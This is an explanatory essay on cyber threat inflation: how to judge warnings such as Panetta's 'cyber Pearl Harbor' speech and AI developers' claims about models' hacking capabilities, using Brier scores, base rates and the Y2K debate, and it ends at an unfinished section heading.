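# Cyber threat inflation and how to make claims about dangerous AI capabilities credible

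## Cyber warnings, AI capability claims and the terms used to judge them

Cyber threat inflation means presenting the danger of computer attacks as larger, more likely or nearer than the available evidence supports. Officials, security companies and journalists have warned of catastrophic attacks since the early 1990s. Some of their warnings were exaggerated, some turned out to be right, and some were too vague to judge. More recently, AI companies have begun to warn the public about dangerous capabilities they find when testing their own systems. In both cases, the speaker knows more than the audience, often has good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, and usually wants something from the audience.

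### Two warnings, 2012 and 2026

On October 11, 2012, US Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta told business executives in New York that foreign intruders were probing the computers that control chemical, electricity and water plants, and had already got into some of them (Panetta, 2012, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*). He said an enemy with that access could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate a city's water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that caused physical destruction and deaths, he warned. As evidence that the threat was getting worse, he cited Shamoon, a virus that had wiped more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company two months earlier. He gave no date or probability for a cyber Pearl Harbor, but he asked Congress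 to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012.

The second warning came on April 7, 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". It gave access to eleven large organisations and more than 40 others so that they could repair their software before models with similar skills spread. It expected such models to spread before long and wrote that the fallout "could be severe", again with no date or probability. Its technical report on the model, *System Card* (2026), attributed the decision to withhold general release largely to the model's hacking skills.

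Both warnings became stronger as other people repeated them. Physics Today's *Cyberattack threat at Pearl Harbor scale* (2012) relayed a New York Times front-page report that hackers could "dismantle the nation's power grid, transportation system, financial networks and government", a longer list than Panetta's own examples of trains, water and power. People usually summarize the Mythos announcement as Anthropic calling the model too dangerous to release. That fairly describes what the company did, but the phrase does not appear in the announcement.

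Panetta's warning contains at least three claims, each needing different evidence. The first, that intruders had entered control systems, is about the past, and the government could document it but mostly chose not to. The second, that such access is enough to derail a train, is one engineers could test on real equipment. The third, that some state or group would actually do it, is about intentions, which no test can settle. Anthropic's warning also mixes different kinds of claims, but its central factual claim is much easier to check because the people who maintain the software can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. For many flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the secret details that will later prove the company had them in April. Its forecast that similar models would soon spread and its judgement that the results could be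 severe are about as unsettled as anything Panetta told the executives.

Informed people disagreed about the announcement from the start. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified, and said so the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Part of the disagreement came from people using the same words for different things.

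### From a flaw to a harm

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone misuse it. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to make the software behave in unauthorised ways. In Epoch AI's example of memory corruption, discovery means reading through a program and spotting a line that could let an outsider overwrite the computer's memory. Exploit development means working out the exact input that overwrites the memory in a useful way, so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's own code. An attacker needs both, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

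The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for the Mythos warning because the most widely repeated figure, thousands of vulnerabilities, concerns discovery. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. They give this as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Showing that older tools could have found the same flaws is therefore a good objection to the headline figure, but it doesn't address this stated reason.

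A capability claim says that an AI system can do a specified harmful task under specified conditions. "Mythos can hack anything" does not qualify because it specifies neither the task nor the conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a claim that does qualify. Epoch AI cites its finding that Mythos Preview completed a particular simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. Others could repeat that test and get a different result. The claim also leaves out a lot, such as whether a real network would have had alert defenders, and a careful reader should not guess at what is missing.

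Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had, so it depends on which tools are used as the baseline. In an invented example, 20 novices in 100 can complete a task with a search engine, 45 with a rival model already on sale, and 50 with the new model. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over the search engine and five over the rival. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic measures against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. That baseline is sensible for estimating how much AI in general has added to the danger, but poor for estimating how much the release of one more model would add. A claim of "significant uplift" that doesn't state its baseline could mean either.

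Even large uplift does not necessarily lead to harm. Anthropic concedes this for biology, where real-world risk also depends on hands-on laboratory knowledge, practical constraints on the attacker and the difficulty of getting materials. In computer security, somebody has to want to attack, have access to the model and find a target that has not yet installed the fix. Developers control some of these conditions. Anthropic's chief executive argues in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes one model released in June 2026 in two configurations. Fable 5 is for the general public and has safeguards that block hacking and biology tasks, while Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards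 lifted. The opportunity for harm therefore differs between them, although the underlying capability is the same.

This is why the absence of a disaster is little evidence about a capability claim. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. That is some evidence about harm, at least in the short run, but almost none about whether either model can build exploits, which is what Anthropic had claimed.

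### Who makes the claims, and what hangs on them

Defence ministers and intelligence agencies use warnings to argue for laws, budgets and powers. When Panetta spoke, his department was spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity and rewriting its rules for operations in cyberspace. Security vendors sell protection against the threats they warn about, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among Anthropic's launch partners. AI developers' claims can affect whether they can sell their models, to whom, and under what regulation. These claims have recently reached investors too, because Anthropic has had to describe the state of its research in its share prospectus.

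Evaluators, a newer group, test models they did not build. Some are public bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, which reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Others are independent, such as the non-profit METR. Evaluators have less at stake in the result than the developer, though they usually depend on the developer for access.

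AI companies use capability claims in written safety frameworks, which list capability thresholds and the precautions that go with each. A threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development; an internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides. For hacking, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without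 human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied this to Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says only that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is at the Critical level. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra is at that level, and anyone who repeats it as the stronger one has inflated it. The weaker claim was still enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to one stage of training on OpenAI's latest models, citing both Astra and a recent security incident. Acting on "cannot rule out" is reasonable if acting late is worse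 than acting early, but it means the public hears about a threshold before anyone knows whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic's framework has loosened over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under this policy, it looked at known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and the automation of research, but not hacking. It states in a footnote that the policy's requirements were not the reason it withheld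 the model. The best-known case of a company holding back a model over its hacking skills was therefore a discretionary choice. That doesn't make the decision insincere, but listeners had no threshold, published in advance, to compare it against.

GovAI counts these companies' frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The frameworks also rely heavily on judgement. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's change log that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

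### Inflation, understatement and keeping score

Whether someone inflated a threat depends on the evidence available when they spoke, regardless of what happened afterwards. A person who announces without evidence that the grid will fail next year has inflated the threat even if the grid does fail. A well-founded estimate of a 10% chance of failure is not inflation, even if the grid stays up.

Understatement, the opposite error, means presenting a danger as smaller, less likely or further off than the evidence supports. It gets less attention, partly because reassuring reports rarely make headlines. One possible case is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR, which had access to non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models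 of that July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) writes in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Both statements can be true, but they leave very different impressions. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed, so the dispute is more about emphasis than about a hidden finding.

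Weak testing can also lead developers to understate a model's capabilities, even when they aren't trying to reassure anyone. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Without these techniques, a model can score lower than it otherwise would. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely in that instance.

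Warnings that state probabilities can be judged more exactly, by their calibration. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them occur. One forecast is not enough to judge calibration, because an event called 80% likely should still fail to happen one time in five.

The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. For every possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract the result (1 if that outcome happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and add up the squares:

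Brier score = Σ (forecast − result)²

A lower score is better. A forecast of 80% yes and 20% no scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 if it does not. With two outcomes, scores range from 0 to 2.

| Stated chance of the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.805 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
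| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Some writers count only the "yes" outcome, which halves every figure, so it is worth checking which version a published score uses.

Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving an honest probability. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states f, the average score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)². The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability. It is the same in both directions, so calling a 10% danger 80% adds as much to the score as calling an 80% danger 10%. The two errors usually don't do equal harm in practice, since a missed attack may be far more damaging than an unnecessary precaution. That is a reason to act on small probabilities, but not to report them as large ones.

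A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and it is the natural place to start before hearing any particular warning. If a type of attack occurs in one year out of 20, a forecaster who says 5% every year averages 0.095 on the Brier score, where lower is better, while one who says 80% averages 1.22, more than twelve times worse. But people remember the year when the attack comes, and in that year the second forecaster scores 0.08 and the first 1.805.

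The difficulty is deciding which kind of event to count. Panetta could point to two attacks that wiped a large energy company's computers, at the Saudi company and at RasGas in Qatar, within weeks of each other in the summer of 2012. But he named no computer attack in his speech that had wrecked American infrastructure and killed people. The absence of such attacks from a short record does not make their probability zero, but the warning then has to rest on something other than a record of such attacks.

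## Scoring past warnings: the "cyber Pearl Harbor" since 1991

Panetta's speech is now 14 years old, and other people had been giving similar warnings for two decades before it, so enough time has passed to score them. The scorer identifies the actor, the event, its size, the deadline and the probability from the original wording of a warning, then compares them with later events and assigns one of four grades.

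- Borne out: an event of the stated kind and size happened before the deadline.
- Not borne out: the deadline passed without it.
- Averted: it did not happen, and there is separate evidence that somebody stopped it.
- Too vague to score: the warning leaves out so much that almost any outcome would fit.

Anyone whose warning failed will be tempted to say the disaster was averted, so the grade "averted" requires evidence of a particular attempt or flaw. In April 2022, for example, defenders in Ukraine, working with the security company ESET, found malicious software inside an energy company. The software was set to start cutting power at a fixed time, and they stopped it. If the only evidence had been that the lights stayed on, nobody could have told whether the defence had worked or no attack had been coming. The Y2K date bug is difficult to grade for the same reason.

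Warnings without a deadline also skew the scoring, because they can come true at any time and so can never be marked wrong. Panetta was still repeating his warning in 2019, as the communication scholars Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton pointed out in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019).

### Panetta's speech, element by element

The official transcript of Panetta's speech gives the following for his central warning, the "cyber Pearl Harbor" itself.

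| Element | What Panetta said | Usable for scoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An "aggressor nation or extremist group"; he named Russia, China and Iran only as countries with, or seeking, cyber capabilities | Barely, since almost any serious attacker would fit |
| Event | Derailed trains, contaminated water or a grid shutdown, perhaps several at once alongside a physical attack | Yes |
| Size | Potentially as destructive as the attacks of September 11, 2001 | Yes, roughly: those attacks killed almost 3,000 people |
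| Deadline | None, though he called it a "pre-9/11 moment" | No |
| Probability | None; attackers "could" do these things | No |

No computer attack on the United States has come close to that size, but Panetta's warning should still be graded "too vague to score" because he gave no deadline. A critic might say that "pre-9/11 moment" implied a few years at most, and many listeners probably heard it that way. The warning failed on that reading, but it relies on a deadline that the critic inferred and Panetta didn't state.

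The attack Panetta warned of might have been averted. Defense News' *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command* describes the speech's influence on the US military's cyber force, which became a standalone combatant command after a decision in 2017. This is evidence of an effort to prevent attacks, but nobody has publicly identified a plot on the scale Panetta described that the force stopped. Congress never passed the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, and Panetta had told the executives that the country would remain vulnerable without such a law.

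Two other claims in the speech have held up much better. Panetta said that intruders had already entered the control systems of American infrastructure. Three years later James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (2015) that foreign actors were developing access to critical infrastructure that they could quickly use for disruption if their intentions changed. He cited private researchers who had found that unknown Russian hackers had compromised at least three suppliers of industrial control systems, so that customers downloaded malicious software along with legitimate updates. Later discoveries support Panetta's claim even more strongly.

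The other claim concerned Shamoon, the virus that had wiped the Saudi oil company's computers. Panetta asked the executives to imagine such an attack on their own businesses. Brookings' *Pentagon chief reveals classified cyber threats that you read in August* mocked this part of the speech because security websites had covered the virus two months earlier. The complaint was fair, but because the evidence was public, outsiders could check it. This was the least dramatic part of the speech and the best guide to what followed. Within five years, attackers had wiped computers at a Las Vegas casino company, a Hollywood studio and some of the world's largest shipping and drug companies.

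### From an "electronic Pearl Harbor" to the Senate in 1998

The security consultant Winn Schwartau told Congress on June 27, 1991 that government and commercial computers were so badly protected that they were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen" (quoted in Schwartau 1994, *Information Warfare*). His next sentence was about Americans losing their privacy. His description of weak defences was hard to dispute, and it did not mention trains, water or deaths.

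It was much weaker as a forecast. Schwartau wrote in the book that a future "computer Chernobyl" was "only a question of who and when", which left open two of the five elements a scorer needs. He repeatedly stressed that he was writing about capability, not intent. In a 2000 foreword, he acknowledged that the electronic Pearl Harbor had not occurred and that some people thought him a Chicken Little. He added that the debate had improved security more than he had thought possible. That may be true, but like the growth of Cyber Command, it isn't evidence that a specific disaster was averted.

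In May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, gave the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs a more specific warning. They said they could make the internet unusable across the country in about half an hour by disrupting the connections between the large network operators. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, repeated the claim the next month in a hearing published as *Cyber Attack* (1998). He also relayed their view that a small, well-resourced group of skilled hackers could shut down utilities and communications and unsettle financial markets.

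L0pht's members said that they themselves could take the American internet offline in half an hour, but they didn't predict that anybody would. Nobody has done so since, so the claim remains untested. Their diagnosis of the internet's weaknesses held up well, though. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most within ten minutes, and disrupted cash machines and airline operations. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company accidentally did to YouTube roughly what L0pht had said it could do to the American internet. While trying to block the site within Pakistan, the company sent out false routing information that took YouTube offline in much of the world for about two hours.

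The same hearing shows how a good warning can be supported with bad evidence. Thompson said defence computers might have suffered as many as 250,000 attacks in 1995, and the CIA director, George Tenet, gave the figure without the "as many as". George Smith's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published that year in Issues in Science and Technology, traced the figure's origin. The Pentagon's information systems agency had received about 500 reports and multiplied them by 500, because it believed that victims reported only 0.2% of intrusions. The computer scientist who had investigated a well-known break-in at an Air Force laboratory called the result bogus, partly because the underlying reports included users' mistakes and harmless queries. Tenet's next statistic was much better. The Defense Department had attacked its own systems 38,000 times as a test and succeeded 65% of the time.

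Smith's sceptical claims should be scored too. He argued that the Pentagon was keeping its best evidence secret, that many of the loudest voices sold security products, and that officials had mistaken teenage nuisances for an enemy. He was largely right about the evidence. But he also argued that computer viruses were nearly useless as weapons, because they spread unpredictably and needed detailed knowledge of the target, and because the antivirus industry would soon produce an antidote. He wrote that if somebody did launch a few in a war, "it's quite likely that no one would notice", but nineteen years later one such virus cost billions of dollars.

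### Who used the phrase, and with what evidence

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) uses the phrase in its title to study the American debate from 1991 until just before the Russian operations against the 2016 presidential election. It combines rhetorical analysis with content analysis, in which researchers sort many texts by the same set of questions. Lawson and Middleton found that the phrase's meaning stayed fairly stable, with speakers nearly always referring to catastrophic physical damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. Government officials did most to drive the concern, and news organisations passed on their claims uncritically, although academic and industry experts objected. The claims were often vague about who would attack and often lacked supporting evidence.

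Like Panetta, these officials were usually clear about the event but not the actor. The study can't settle how dangerous the world was, because it measures what people said in public, and an official with good classified evidence looks the same in a newspaper as one with none. The period also includes the first blackout caused by hackers, although it happened in Ukraine.

Conway (2008), in *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal*, gives journalists a larger role, arguing that American media helped to construct the threat of cyberterrorism as well as spread it, mainly through stories in which somebody shuts down the power grid. One of her examples is a 1998 scenario in Wired magazine by the analyst John Arquilla. Suspicion passes from a jihadist group to China and Russia and then to a shadowy figure in Afghanistan, before the culprits turn out to be a coalition of states and drug traffickers. In 2001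 the New Yorker attributed the ability to crash satellite systems to "sophisticated terrorists (or hostile governments)". Conway's account is compatible with Lawson and Middleton's if officials raised the alarm and writers supplied the scenarios; neither group needed to decide who the enemy was to do so.

The phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" was eventually used even outside its previously stable meaning. In December 2020 a guest on Fox Business applied it to a fictitious plot to rig voting machines, and an article republished by the Cato Institute criticized this use.

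### A forecast that could have failed

Five months after Panetta's speech, Clapper gave the Senate a very different assessment. He saw a "remote chance" of a major attack on American infrastructure within two years (Garamone, 2013, *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*). By "major" he meant causing long-lasting disruption over a wide area, such as a regional power outage. His forecast included an event, a size, a deadline and a rough probability. In 2015 the US intelligence agencies' written standard defined "remote" as 1% to 5%. The two years passed without such an attack. If Clapper meant 5%, his Brier score, summed over both outcomes, was 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is close to perfect.

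That result deserves only modest credit, because anybody who says "probably not" about a rare event will score well in most years. Clapper's accompanying forecast was harder to get right. He said that less skilled but highly motivated actors might attack in retaliation or provocation, and might get into poorly protected control systems, but would probably be unable to do much with that access. In 2013 an Iranian hacker entered the control system of a small dam in New York State, whose gate happened to be disconnected for maintenance. In 2014 Iran attacked the Sands casino company and North Korea attacked Sony. *Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Clapper, 2015) called these the first destructive cyber attacks by states on US soil. All three incidents fell within the two years.

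Clapper did take the general danger seriously. In his 2013 testimony, he put cyber first among the transnational threats. In February 2015, he told senators that the country still had to prepare for a "cyber armageddon", although constant smaller attacks worried him more, according to Nextgov's *DNI worries about cumulative, not catastrophic, cyber threat* (2015). By September he was predicting low-to-moderate attacks whose costs would add up, and he pointed to the theft of 21.5 million people's records from the government's personnel office.

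In September, Clapper called a catastrophic attack remote "from any particular actor". Shortening this to "a catastrophic attack is remote" understates the threat, because the chance that at least one actor attacks is higher than the chance that a particular one does. If, for illustration, ten actors each had an independent 3% chance of carrying out such an attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

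### What attackers did

The Ukrainian power cuts were the best evidence for the warnings. On December 23, 2015, intruders took over controls at three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours. A year later, another attack cut about a fifth of Kyiv's supply for roughly an hour. The attacks showed that hackers could cause real blackouts. Sceptics could reply that engineers soon restored the supply by hand. But the security company Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had also tried and failed to disable equipment that protects the grid from physical damage, so they may have wanted more than a short blackout.

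NotPetya, in June 2017, is the strongest case against the sceptics on cost. Russian military intelligence hid the program in an update for Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it was wiping computers at companies around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 of them. The White House put total losses at about $10 billion. Six of the worst-hit companies together disclosed losses of roughly $2.3 billion, so most of the total is an estimate of damage that nobody has publicly itemised. Even the lower figure refutes Smith's view that a virus in wartime would pass unnoticed. But he was right about one drawback, since the program spread beyond its target and reached companies in Russia too.

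NotPetya also fits badly with Clapper's expectation of low-to-moderate attacks. It wasn't a cyber Pearl Harbor in Panetta's sense either, since it caused no physical destruction and the United States was not the main target. Neither camp had focused on this kind of catastrophe, which spread by accident through ordinary office computers.

In May 2021 a criminal gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, while motorists emptied filling stations across the Southeast. This supports the warning that a computer attack can interrupt an essential service, but those who gave it were mostly wrong about how that would happen. The gang had encrypted business computers, and the company itself stopped the fuel as a precaution. The attackers were also criminals,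 whereas Panetta had told the executives that the greater danger went "beyond crime".

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 came closest to testing the combination of computer and physical attacks that Panetta had called the most destructive possibility. Around the start of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, and they kept attacking for years. Most of their targets were civilian and government services with few visible links to the Ukrainian armed forces, according to studies cited by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An analyst quoted by Carnegie thought the aim was to frighten people. In October 2022 hackers caused a local blackout during a wave of missile strikes, but the missiles did far more damage to the grid. This is good evidence for the sceptics, at least about wars in which the attacker can bomb power stations. An attacker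 an ocean away might choose computer attacks instead.

American planners seem to have drawn a similar lesson. A commentary in War on the Rocks described the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy as a turn to "cyber realism" after at least two decades of talk about a cyber Pearl Harbor.

That same year Microsoft and the US government exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, inside American infrastructure. In February 2024 US agencies said the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations, had kept its access to some of them for at least five years, and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. A small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts later said the hackers had been in its network for more than 300 days before it found them. Panetta's claim about access therefore looks sound, and officials' alarm seems reasonable. Volt Typhoon is not known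 to have switched anything off. Its intent to disrupt these organisations is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because a small-town water utility has little information that would justify years of spying.

### How one scenario hides another

Lawson and Middleton's main argument, in C4ISRNET, is that 25 years of preparing for explosions and blackouts drew the United States' attention away from the kind of attack it faced in 2016, when Russian intelligence officers stole emails from Democratic Party officials and had them published. They quote James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who compared the focus on infrastructure to a "cyber Maginot Line", after the chain of French border fortresses that the German army went around in 1940.

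Governments use the attack scenarios they expect to decide which assets to list as critical, who should guard them and what counts as a warning sign. Power stations were on the American list of critical infrastructure in 2016, but the government added voting systems only in January 2017, after the election. A party chairman's email account would not have qualified before or after that change. An analyst watching for signs of a destructive attack could have seen the theft of emails from such an account and filed it as ordinary spying, which it resembled until the emails became public.

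In an earlier case that Conway describes, American officials worried in the late 1990s that enemies would avoid the country's military strength by attacking its computers. The attackers on September 11, 2001 avoided it by hijacking aircraft instead. Fear of cyber attack then grew, although the hijackings were hardly evidence of a cyber threat.

How much harm the fixation did is harder to establish. The Obama administration also hesitated in 2016 because it feared looking partisan, and it might have done so whatever metaphor officials had been using. Lawson and Middleton credit Clapper with having been right, but in his September 2015 statement he anticipated hackers secretly altering data, so he too missed the possibility of an attack on an election. Someone can reject the catastrophic scenario and still fail to foresee the one that happens. A practical defence is to list, next to any vivid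 scenario, two or three other ways an attacker could get the same benefit.

### A rough base rate for very large losses

The outcomes allow a crude estimate of how often the worst attacks happen. No attack matching Panetta's description happened in the 35 years from 1991 to 2025. If the yearly chance of one were p, the chance of 35 years without one would be (1 − p)³⁵, which is about 5% when p is 8% and about 49% when p is 2%. The quiet period is therefore good evidence against a yearly chance of 8% or more, but it would be unsurprising if the chance were 2% or almost zero.

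NotPetya is the only well-supported case of a cyberattack that cost $10 billion or more worldwide. One such attack in 35 years gives a base rate of about 3% a year, or roughly one chance in four over a decade. Because this estimate rests on a single event, standard statistical methods give a range from under 0.1% to about 15% a year. The rate also depends on the starting year. Few companies in 1991 had networks through which malware like NotPetya could spread, and counting only from 2010 doubles the rate to about 6%. Some estimates for the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 also reach $10 billion, and including it would double the 35-year rate. A few per cent a year is a reasonable starting estimate, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

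A base rate is only useful while the conditions behind it last, and AI may be changing them. In 2013, Clapper called the chance of a major attack remote because countries with the necessary skill, such as Russia and China, were unlikely to attack, and everybody else lacked the skill. AI systems that can build exploits undermine the second reason.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose four skilled states each have a 1% chance per year of attempting an attack on this scale, and half of all attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 4 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.02 a year. Now suppose AI brings in 20 less cautious groups, each with a 5% chance per year of trying and a 10% chance of success. They add 0.1 a year, which raises the total to 0.12, six times the original. If defenders use the same AI systems to repair their software, and this halves every attacker's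 chance of success, the total falls to 0.06, which is still three times the original.

Hacking capability has spread quickly before, on a small scale. In April 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack in May, and Russia built it into NotPetya in June. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. NotPetya, the only $10 billion attack in the count, came within three months of the leak. Russia was already a skilled attacker, so the leak was not the whole cause.

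Attacks of that size are too rare to show quickly whether their rate has changed. Even if the rate had doubled from 3% to 6% a year, the most likely number of such attacks over the next decade would still be zero. Attacks that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars happen far more often, so a forecaster who counts those consistently could notice a change within a few years.

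## Judging a warning that was acted on: Y2K

Warnings about the year 2000 computer fault, or Y2K, had an exact deadline, unlike Panetta's. They are still hard to score, because governments and companies spent years repairing their computers before that date. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had prevented a disaster, and others that there had never been much danger.

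### What a quiet New Year could show

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage space by recording only the last two digits of a year. Their programs went wrong when they compared, sorted or subtracted dates on either side of 2000. To find the age of somebody born in 1960, a program would subtract 60 from 99 in 1999 and get 39, but a year later it would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Programs could also fail well before 2000, as soon as they handled a date in that year. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an insurer that offered customers cover running from 1996 to 1900. Martyn Thomas is well informed but not neutral, because he led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years.

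A programmer could fix the fault by storing every year as four digits, or by adding a rule that read years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. Most of the money went on finding the affected dates among millions of lines of code and testing the changes. Embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and power stations, caused more alarm because owners often couldn't tell whether a chip kept track of the date. If enough of them stopped at once, one failure might set off others. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned that significant economic damage was likely in the short term, though it stressed the uncertainty.

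John Koskinen, who ran the US government's Y2K effort, made the warning conditional. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) quotes him as saying that two years before the deadline it had been clear to him that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody did any more work. People did a great deal more work, so his prediction was never tested.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the quiet New Year supports the claim that officials exaggerated the danger. It is the probability of a quiet night if they exaggerated, divided by the probability if they didn't. In a well-prepared country, a quiet night was almost certain if officials exaggerated, say 99% likely, and still perhaps 90% likely if they didn't but the repairs were good. The ratio is 1.1, so the quiet night barely favours the claim. A quiet night in a country with similar computers and few repairs would be much stronger evidence. If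 the danger was real, such a country might have had only a 20% chance of one, which would make the ratio about five. The percentages are invented, but they show why the argument is mostly about places that did little.

The computer security researcher Ross Anderson made this comparison before the event. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reports that large British companies were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing, so at least one group had to be wrong.

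### The case that officials inflated the danger

Quiggin, an Australian economist who wrote newspaper articles in 1999 doubting the danger, relies heavily on the example of Italy. Most observers thought it the worst-prepared rich country. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italians repaired only critical systems, and most campaigners thought they had done even that inadequately. Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem. As late as November 8, 1999, the British campaign body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. By the time midnight approached in New York, computer failures had evidently not affected the European countries that had done little to prepare.

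Small firms allow a comparison within countries. The United States had more than 23 million of them. Surveys had found many unprepared, but few reported trouble in January 2000. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, explained that firms rarely report problems they can fix quickly. Quiggin took this as an admission that "fix on failure", or waiting for a system to break and then repairing it, had worked.

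He also argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Forecasters had predicted failures on January 1 and September 9 of that year, because programmers sometimes used nines to mark the end of a file. January 1 passed quietly, as September 9 later did. Many organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year, so their accounting systems were already handling the new dates. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000 (65 ÷ 35 is roughly 1.9). Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so that ratio implied none in 2000 either.

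This last inference is weaker than it looks, because the quiet months of 1999 were strong evidence against hundreds of critical failures but not against a handful. If critical failures happen independently and the expected number for 1999 was three, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would be between five and six. Many large companies had also aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, so their experience in 1999 doesn't show how unrepaired systems would have fared.

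In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a US Commerce Department study published six weeks before the deadline, Brown and Campbell (1999) expected software failures to be spread over many months but most embedded chip failures to come around the New Year. A calm 1999 was therefore good evidence about accounting software but poor evidence about power stations, which relied on embedded chips.

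### The case for a crisis averted

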